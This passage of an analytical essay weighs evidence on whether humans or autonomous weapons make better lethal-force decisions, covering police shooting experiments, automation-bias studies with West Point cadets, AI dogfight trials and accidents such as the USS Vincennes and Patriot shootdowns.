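Most experiments on that second problem involve police officers, who have to make similar decisions and are easier to recruit than soldiers at war. In a typical "shoot/don't-shoot" test, a suspect appears suddenly, and the participant has to fire if the suspect is armed and hold fire if not. Researchers need to count both failures to shoot armed suspects and shootings of unarmed ones. Suppose an officer shoots 85 of 100 armed suspects and 10 of 100 unarmed ones when calm, but 95 and 20 when frightened. The frightened officer may be just as good at telling the two apart, but readier to fire when unsure.

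*Shoot or don't shoot?* put 36 police officers through a video test of this kind. In half the experiment, a cannon could fire small plastic bullets back at them. Officers are "more inclined to shoot when they're anxious", according to the paper's subtitle. This fits Arkin's argument that fear for their own lives makes soldiers fire too soon. Some of the increase in shooting may have been sensible, though, because the cannon also made it riskier to wait.

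In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, a suspect approached officers with either a plastic knife or an electrical one. Officers fired earlier when the knife was electrical, although they judged the suspect's distance the same way. When they only had to say when they would shoot, the type of knife made no difference to the timing. What people say they would do under threat may therefore be a poor guide to what they do when armed.

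Pressure seems to affect aim more than judgement. A meta-analysis by Cooper and colleagues found that pressure reduced shooting accuracy by 14.8% but only slightly increased the chance of a wrong decision, according to *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* (Ibrahim, Wittig and Herzberg, 2026). Time pressure is part of the reason, because a shooter first swings the weapon roughly towards the target and then makes fine corrections, which hurrying cuts short.

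The gap in accuracy is larger in real shootings. New York police officers hit their target with 30% of shots when nobody fired back and 18% when somebody did, according to figures that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. Some of that gap may arise because people who shoot at the police are also more likely to be moving or behind cover.

Good decisions also depend on where people look. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, reports that when elite officers correctly shot armed suspects, the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand rose from 18% to 71%. An officer who looks mainly at the suspect's face will find it harder to tell a phone from a gun.

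Researchers disagree about whether the most stressed people make the worst decisions. *New Study Stress Training and the Objective Reasonableness Standard*, by the police training company Force Science, summarises a study in which 27% of officers made at least one error involving lethal force during a simulated call. Officers with the strongest physical reactions to stress made six times as many of these errors. But in *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance*, a 2025 study of simulated encounters with people in a mental health crisis, officers with lower arousal were more likely to make a lethal error. Poor scores on cognitive tests didn't predict these errors.

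People may do best at a moderate level of arousal, and worse when they are half asleep or terrified. This old idea could reconcile these results, and it is probably true to some extent. But a curve that rises and then falls can fit almost any pair of findings unless researchers say in advance where the peak is. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a group of police recruits who showed strong physical signs of stress in their first realistic scenario but still shot as accurately as they did when calm.

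In an experiment with 140 German student officers in a shooting simulator, heart-rate measurements didn't predict precision. The students' confidence in their own shooting predicted it moderately. More confident students felt less stress, which explained about 18% of that link. Nobody was threatening the students, so the results may not hold for people who are really afraid.

### Training people to hold fire

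If stress makes people shoot too readily, an army could try training them to shoot more carefully before deciding to replace them with autonomous weapons. *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* reports an experiment by Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff. According to Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015), 88 young adults played a Nintendo Wii game in which they had to shoot armed people quickly and spare unarmed civilians. Those with more attention problems shot more civilians. Restlessness and other signs of physical impulsiveness made no difference, so the researchers attributed the errors to cognitive problems rather than physical impulsiveness.

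One group then did three one-hour sessions of computer exercises in stopping a response they had already started. A control group practised searching for things on a screen. When everybody played the game again, the trained group shot fewer civilians than before and the control group hadn't changed. The trained group also hit more of the right targets, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to shoot.

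The experiment used a Wii game, so its results may not hold in a firefight. *Response Inhibition and Shooting Performance Under Threat*, a student thesis, adds that the game didn't threaten the players, and that Biggs and his colleagues never measured whether the exercises made people better at stopping themselves. Something else in the training could have produced the improvement. The experiment also didn't show how long the improvement lasts.

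Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, dealt with part of the objection by testing trained police officers with their own weapons and live ammunition, and again found that cognitive training helped. In a randomised trial with 87 participants, Martaindale (2021) found that people who spent only 20 minutes learning to identify weapons made a third as many decision errors as the control group.

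People can also partly get used to being shot at. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 police officers face an opponent who fired soap cartridges. At first, all of them shot less accurately under fire. After some of the officers trained against an opponent who shot back, being fired at no longer made those officers less accurate. In a meta-analysis, Cooper and colleagues estimated a 10.6% benefit from early training under pressure compared with traditional training.

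Participants know that a soap cartridge hurts but won't kill them, and researchers can't ethically make them believe they are about to die. The experiments therefore probably understate how much fear impairs people in the worst moments of combat. They may also understate the value of real combat experience.

### What combat records can and can't show

Records of real wars cover soldiers who feared for their lives, but they have other problems. The most famous claim about soldiers under fire comes from S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that no more than about a quarter of American riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical fight, even when they were in danger. He said he learned this by interviewing whole companies soon after battle.

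In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller looked for the evidence behind Marshall's figure and found no sign that Marshall had ever collected it. Marshall's surviving notes contained no statistics on firing, and a colleague who had accompanied him to interviews couldn't remember him asking who had fired. Some soldiers surely held their fire, but nobody knows how many, and a soldier might do so because he was terrified, because he couldn't see anyone to shoot at, or because he didn't want to kill. People still use Marshall's figure to argue that humans are naturally reluctant to kill. They could equally use it to argue for replacing soldiers with machines that always fire, but it is too weak to support either conclusion.

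Friendly-fire statistics are more solid but easy to misread. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces killed about 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action, or 24%. That share is high largely because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans, so it isn't good evidence that soldiers had become very bad at recognising their own side. If Iraqi forces had killed 1,000 Americans and friendly fire had still killed 35, the share would have been about 3%.

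Measuring how well people identify targets requires knowing how often they met friendly forces and could have fired on them, but nobody counts the times when a gunner recognises a friendly tank and holds fire. Any comparison with autonomous weapons has the same problem. If an army replaced its gunners with machines and then fought a stronger enemy, friendly fire might make up a smaller share of its casualties even if the machines were worse at identifying targets, because the enemy would inflict more casualties.

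### Anger and the treatment of civilians

The best-known data on how American soldiers treated civilians come from MHAT IV, an army mental health team's 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. The survey is also the source of the figures on how many soldiers and Marines would not report a comrade for hurting an innocent person.

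Soldiers who were very angry, or who had seen a lot of combat, were roughly twice as likely to admit mistreatment. Arkin used the survey because this finding supports the view that war makes people behave worse, but it doesn't prove that combat was the cause. Soldiers in violent areas also had more contact with civilians they suspected of helping the enemy, and some may have been angry before they arrived.

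Opponents of autonomous weapons can cite the same survey. About nine in ten troops reported no mistreatment, in a long and frustrating war against enemies who looked like civilians. The true number is probably lower, since people don't always admit to mistreatment even anonymously. Mistreatment also varied with the quality of leadership, so commanders can reduce it without replacing soldiers with machines. Kicking a prisoner or smashing up a house usually happens during searches and arrests, which an autonomous missile or drone wouldn't carry out. The survey is much weaker evidence on whether troops choose their targets badly.

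### Worse than what?

*Enhancement of modern defense capabilities*, a paper on combining neuroscience with AI, says that stress strongly affects people's thinking but has no influence on a virtual adviser. This is correct, but it leaves out how well each performs without stress, and an adviser unaffected by stress could still give bad advice.

Suppose, with invented figures, that rested soldiers mistakenly shoot 2% of the civilians they meet and exhausted soldiers shoot 6%. A machine that shoots 4% would do better than the exhausted soldiers but worse than the rested ones, and one that shoots 10% would do worse than both. An experiment that finds such a rise among soldiers can't show whether a machine would do better, because it didn't test one, although people often cite the rise as if it settled the question.

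Even in the first case, the army could instead give soldiers more sleep, train them to hold fire, or send the decision to someone further away. If none of these is possible in a particular fight, the machine may be the best choice there, but that conclusion is much narrower than the claim that people make combat decisions badly.

Smoke, dust and damaged sensors can also make software less accurate without slowing it down or, possibly, lowering its confidence scores. A fair trial would therefore test soldiers after two nights without sleep on a battlefield, and test the software on the same battlefield.

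### Operators far from the fighting

Many people who might approve an autonomous weapon's attacks would not be under fire. Crews of remotely piloted drones often work in ground stations thousands of kilometres from their targets, so they don't need to shoot first to save themselves.

A drone crew may watch the same building for an entire shift while nothing happens, and then have to decide within a few minutes whether to kill someone. In US Air Force surveys, drone crews have reported high levels of exhaustion, which they blamed more often on long hours, changing shifts and staff shortages than on the violence they see on screen. They may also watch a person for days before an attack and then see the results in detail, which some find very distressing.

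Boredom makes it hard to pay attention. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had volunteers supervise several simulated drones for four hours with very little to do, the volunteers spent much of the time distracted. In the 2025 police study, officers with low arousal made more lethal errors, which may reflect the same problem. But police officers in a simulated encounter and volunteers in a laboratory are imperfect substitutes for an experienced drone crew, and there is little public evidence on how often tired or bored crews choose the wrong target.

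If boredom is the main problem, a commander can use fairly ordinary remedies: shorten shifts, keep them at regular hours, or bring in a rested person when an attack becomes likely. These measures cost money and need more staff. Automation makes the problem harder in one respect, because operators have less to keep them awake as the software does more of the work.

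## Experiments on people working with machine advice

A machine's advice can improve people's decisions, but it also exposes them to two opposite errors, automation bias and algorithm aversion.

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing something because the machine gave no alert). Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example of aversion, the rejection of correct advice. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

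Making people more sceptical of a machine's advice can reduce automation bias but increase aversion. In an invented example, a machine gives 100 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones, and an operator accepts 90 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. After a warning that the machine makes mistakes, the operator accepts 70 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Automation bias has fallen from 75% to 40%, but aversion has risen from 10% to 30%, and total errors have risen from 25 to 38. If the operator instead learns what the machine's mistakes look like, they might still accept 90 of the right ones but only 8 of the wrong ones, which would reduce automation bias by the same amount without increasing aversion.

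### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, to identify pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy. The cadets had to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft.

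After most of these answers, the cadets received advice and could change their minds. The researchers decided at random whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in an earlier survey in nine countries. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

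The researchers measured the two errors using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The evidence that cadets are less prone to automation bias is fairly good. The percentages are shares of all the rounds in the first row, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they understate how often people follow wrong advice. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for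 differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

The aversion figures are much harder to interpret. About half of the advice was right, so aversion in 44.4% of all rounds would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice, which is unlikely. The figure seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

If half the advice was right and people's first answers were as good as in practice, cadets received right advice after about 59 wrong first answers. They switched in 29 of these cases, or about half. The public switched in 78 of about 382 such cases, or a fifth. This rough correction suggests that cadets were better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. The estimate could be well off, because practice had no time limit, but it casts doubt on the finding that the two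 groups were equally averse.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets learn about military technology and AI whatever subject they study. The cadets in the study were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people.

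But knowing more about AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group people were in. Cadets may simply have been better at the task or tried harder. There were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. But practice scores didn't predict automation bias either, so ability at the task can't be the whole explanation.

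Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers treat this as a sign of well-judged trust. That might be true in a real army, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

There are other reasons to be careful. Cadets are not combat officers, and in the experiment they were not under fire and their mistakes could not kill anyone. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became familiar with AI in between. The experiment didn't test errors of omission, so it can't show whether cadets would notice an enemy aircraft that the machine had missed. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a person who keeps their first answer may be confident in it without distrusting the machine.

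They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend testing sergeants, mid-career officers and people from other services next. Serving operators may behave differently from cadets, particularly after months of using a system that is nearly always right.

### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn scored each person on knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

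People with a little knowledge of AI deferred to it most. Those with the lowest AI knowledge scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little become overconfident. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, while experts know where it fails.

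This pattern is plausible, but the survey is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one because the advice was correct, which is not an error. The low figure for experts also depends on few people, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also did not randomly assign knowledge of AI, so knowledgeable people may have differed from everyone else in other ways.

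People also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to see. This can be sensible, since someone who can't see the tail has good reason to ask for help. In combat, people are therefore likely to rely most on a machine in smoke, darkness or bad weather, when its own sensors may also work less well.

Horowitz and Kahn found that the public was more willing to follow an AI than a human analyst when the adviser was still in testing, but preferred the human when the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

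### When a person and a machine do better together

The aircraft experiments compare people with and without advice, so they don't show whether an army would do better to let the machine decide alone. Finding out requires testing the person alone, the machine alone and the two together.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as an operator does when deciding whether to attack.

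The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the machine, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the machine was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the machine's alone.

One set of experiments used equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. In the task of picking out fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In the task of identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and the two together 90%.

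In more than 95% of the human-machine combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, an army can't expect much from a reviewer who would be poor at identifying targets without help, and it may not be able to save on training by giving operators better software.

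These results support the claim that removing people can improve decisions, but only where the machine is better in the conditions where an army will use it. Vaccaro and colleagues found out which was better by testing both, but an army at war may not know. A machine that outperformed people in a desert exercise could do worse than them in a town, or anywhere the enemy has learned to build good decoys. Using a person and a machine together may then be a sensible hedge, even if one of them alone would have done better.

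The experiments also varied widely, and their participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid jobs online. Measures such as accuracy usually count every mistake equally. If a reviewer stops one attack on a hospital and three on enemy trucks, the system becomes less accurate, but most people would still want to keep the reviewer.

### Newer models

The AI systems in those experiments are now old. The researchers' update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, draws on 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set, and covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

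The second figure looks worse than the 0.23 of 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that the problem has grown. It does show that newer AI hasn't eliminated the problem. There is also reason to expect the problem to grow, because improving machines will outperform people at more tasks, and those are the tasks in which a person has tended to make the results worse.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included a test of the AI alone. The rest can show that the AI helped people, but not whether the people added anything to what the AI could do alone. A military trial that compares operators with and without a new tool, but doesn't test the tool alone, would have the same limitation.

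AI agents carried out the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each step and warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread them. The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes months, so the newest models are probably underrepresented. A chatbot that helps someone write a report is also quite different from software that finds tanks in a video feed.

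### AI against fighter pilots

Air combat is one of the few military tasks in which researchers have pitted a machine directly against a person. The best-known contest is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2020. The aim was to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022).

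Eight teams entered. The winner, a small company called Heron Systems, then faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" on 20 August. Heron's AI won 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the contest. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with a joystick. The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that he had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the AI's aggressive attacks, but never fired a shot.

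The conditions of the contest favoured the AI. Aviation Week's *DARPA* notes that it had perfect information about both aircraft, simulated F-16s built from open-source models. In real combat, a pilot or an AI has to work out where the enemy is from imperfect sensors. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) adds that the fights were one against one and used only forward-firing guns, as in the Second World War. A DARPA commentator praised the AI's "superhuman aiming ability" but said the trials were in no way definitive.

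If the two had been equally good, the AI would have won all five rounds only about 3% of the time, so the result is strong evidence that the AI was better than this pilot in this simulator. It provides little evidence about how the AI would do against other pilots, and even less about how it would do in real aircraft.

DARPA and the US Air Force then tested AI in a real jet, the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing software. It made 21 test flights under the same research programme between December 2022 and September 2023, including the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a jet with a human pilot. The Air Force says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*).

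Officials refused to say who won, citing national security, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). They said that the AI had "performed well" but that gaps remained between simulation and real flight. So the public doesn't know whether the 5–0 result carried over to real aircraft.

### What the safety pilots did

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the dogfights and could switch the AI off. Kohler reports that they never had to. This is encouraging, but there were only 21 flights. Even if all of them had included a dogfight, pilots who needed to step in on one flight in ten, on average, could easily get through 21 without doing so.

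The safety pilots also had a much narrower job than an operator in combat. They made sure the jet flew safely and didn't crash into the other one. They didn't have to decide whether the other aircraft was hostile, because everyone knew it was part of the test. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, they would have closed a gap of 2,000 feet in just over a second. A safety pilot would hardly have had time to see what the AI did and then react, so they would have had to recognise a dangerous approach several seconds earlier.

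In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reports that the AI flying the aircraft pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour.

Tests in April 2026 removed one of the AI's advantages in the simulator by making it follow a real T-38 training jet using an infrared sensor, whose data are noisy and incomplete. Earlier tests of such aircraft had typically fed the AI simulated sensor data, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the AI carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights. A safety pilot was again on board.

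These intercepts are better evidence than the AlphaDogfight Trials that AI can cope with real sensors. But an intercept only puts the aircraft in a position to attack, and the figure of 27 is a count, not a success rate. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the AI effective and reliable, but the company is assessing its own product. In parallel tests, the Air Force tried safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking its users' limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Such rules could take over some of the safety pilot's work, because software can enforce a minimum distance faster than a person can.

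By July 2026 AI was also flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit (DARPA, 2026). A pilot in the cockpit monitors the AI and can take control with a switch. DARPA plans to test several aircraft together and to move on to fights in which the two sides can't see each other. It says "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and how far people could trust it there. The Air Force also wants to apply the lessons to uncrewed aircraft, which would have no safety pilot on board as they flew alongside crewed fighters.

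### Designs that help and what they cost in time

An army that wants to keep a person in the decision can try to improve that person's contribution by changing how they work with the machine.

One possible way to reduce automation bias is to make the operator judge the target before seeing the machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the best methods make people think critically and check the machine's answer independently. Their own experiment can't show how much a first judgement helps, because every participant had to make one.

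An independent judgement is useful even from someone less accurate than the machine. Suppose a machine identifies 90% of aircraft correctly and a person 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree about 74% of the time, and about 97% of those shared answers will be right. An army that fired only when both identified an aircraft as an enemy would fire by mistake far less often than one that relied on the machine alone, though it would have to look again at about a quarter of the aircraft. An operator who copies the machine's answer adds nothing, because the two then always agree. The benefit also shrinks if the same smoke or decoy causes both to make mistakes.

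Operators take longer to make a judgement and then compare it with the machine's than to approve a recommendation. If the first takes eleven seconds and the second takes four, the extra seven seconds would mean stopping the supersonic missile in the earlier ship example 5.5 km away instead of 9 km. The same delay would hardly matter in a planned strike on a bridge.

Showing how confident the machine is takes the operator less time, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly affected the results. In their 2026 update, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but the studies that used them may have differed in other ways. Explanations also take time to read, and Kahn and colleagues warn that ones that are too simple or too demanding can encourage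 misplaced trust.

Confidence levels might be more useful for deciding what to review. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations. It labels 80 "high confidence" and gets 99% of those right, but only 70% of the other 20. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each recommendation needs almost 17 minutes to check them all. Checking only the other 20 takes a little over three minutes and covers, on average, six of the machine's 6.8 mistakes. This works only if the confidence levels are accurate, and an enemy would try to build decoys that the machine identifies with high confidence.

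Training people on the machine's failures takes time before a battle but very little during one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation bias, which reported that people made more automation bias errors when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has never seen the machine fail may stop checking it. Instructors could therefore include wrong recommendations in exercises and afterwards show operators which ones they missed. If instructors only taught operators that the machine can be wrong, they might replace automation bias with aversion to the machine's advice.

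Giving the person and the machine different parts of the work may be the most promising change. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis tried this in a planned way, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the much larger 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to people alone and to whichever did better alone, the person or the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove the division caused the better results.

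DARPA's air combat programme follows the same idea. The AI would fly and fight while the pilot commanded a group of drones and concentrated on the wider mission. This could save the pilot time. But if a pilot commands four drones and each finds a target in the same minute, the pilot has 15 seconds for each decision.

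## Accidents and near misses with deployed weapons

Accident investigators study cases where people died, whereas in a laboratory nobody dies when an operator wrongly trusts or overrules a machine. Investigators sometimes have recordings that show, to the second, what the equipment displayed. If they can establish what the machine showed, what people did and how long they had, they can judge whether more or less human control would have changed the result.

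### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack. The data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, computers and missiles, differed from what the crew believed. The table compares the crew's beliefs with the Aegis data, using the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

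| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Rising, to more than 13,000 feet when the captain fired | Falling by 1,000 feet per mile |
| Transponder signal | Mode III only | Mode II, with a code that Iranian F-14s used |
| Type of aircraft | None, because Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

A transponder is a radio that answers a radar's query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Early in the airliner's flight, a sailor's console picked up a single Mode II signal. Investigators thought it might have come from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left, because the sailor had not adjusted his equipment's range setting to follow the airliner. *The Fog of War: USS Vincennes Tragedy*, by the Navy's historians, adds that another sailor checked the flight timetable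 and found no match. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

The inquiry doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which was still a matter for human judgement. Aegis gave the crew accurate data, which they misread or ignored, but no conclusion for them to reject. The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion.

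The mistake about altitude is the hardest to explain. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing, and towards the end he was reportedly shouting. The officer who advised the captain passed these reports on without checking the display in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Medical experts who assisted the investigators thought that stress and "scenario fulfilment" might explain the petty officer's reports. Arkin hopes machines could avoid scenario fulfilment.

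About seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers heard of a possible threat roughly four minutes before he decided, and had less than a minute for the final decision. He held fire at 20 miles, although his adviser wanted to shoot, because the ship had detected no electronic emissions that would confirm an attack. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. Crowe thought this report was unlikely to have determined the decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and had ordered the inquiry, thought the last such report may have been pivotal. Both men were judging their own forces, and they concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew.

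The crew of the frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft and correctly judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The Sides wasn't in the gun battle, so its crew could pay more attention to the aircraft.

A machine acting alone might not have shot down the airliner, since it wouldn't have confused climbing with descending, but that depends on its instructions. American crews in the Gulf were told to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", guidance that Crist later ordered his staff to correct. An automatic weapon programmed with that rule could have shot down the airliner even if it read all its data correctly.

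American commanders were readier to fire because of an attack on the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, when an Iraqi jet hit it with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark never fired back, and its automatic Phalanx gun was in standby mode, so more automation might have saved the sailors. The United States then reminded its commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Their greater readiness to fire contributed to the deaths of 290 civilians just over a year later.

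### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system tracks objects by radar and identifies them. MIT Technology Review explains that the system shows its crew the results as icons and sends coded queries to aircraft to check whether they are friendly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three people. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

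British military investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the Patriot's identification queries, probably because its own identification equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The investigators thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. Human approval of the attack did little more than confirm the system's mistake.

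The F/A-18 case involved even less human choice. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but didn't order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and shot down the F/A-18.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. The board also blamed poor identification systems and the lack of a way to combine a Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

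The crews were also badly prepared to catch the system's mistakes. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that it had trained them mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had withered. John Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who helped assess human performance after the shootings, described a culture in which crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. The Army had automated most of their work, then expected them to supervise the system without the expertise they would have gained by doing that work themselves.

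Hawley wanted the people who supervise Patriot's automation to have much deeper training. He didn't conclude that the Army should switch off the automation, which crews need against ballistic missiles. His recommendation fits the experiments in which people improved on a machine mainly when they were good at the task themselves.

In both shootings the system misidentified an aircraft as a missile. A rule requiring a person's approval to fire at aircraft, but not at missiles, would therefore still have let it fire without approval. Treaties and national policies that exempt missile defence depend on the same distinction, so they protect aircrews only if the weapon can reliably tell aircraft from missiles or a person can check in time.

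### Less than a minute in Tehran, eight hours in Kabul

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it hadn't closed its airspace.

Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the unit had moved its mobile missile launcher and failed to realign it with north. The launcher's bearings were therefore wrong by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like a target approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the required permission less than a minute after detecting the aircraft.

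An automatic weapon would have had the same wrong bearings and might have fired sooner. A working connection to a commander who could see civilian flights would probably have saved the airliner, and software that blocked firing until the crew had checked the alignment might have too. The Iranian investigators were examining their own country's forces, and a Canadian forensic team later criticised them for leaving much of the forces' conduct unexplained. The Canadians found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

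On 29 August 2021, American analysts followed a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul for about eight hours before a US drone struck it. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the analysts were looking for another attacker in a white Corolla. The driver they followed, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he loaded into the car probably held water. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

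The drones' cameras seem to have worked properly. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. He found that the video showed a child near the target two minutes before the launch, but thought this was easy to miss at the time. He recommended that strike teams include someone whose job is to question the others' conclusions.

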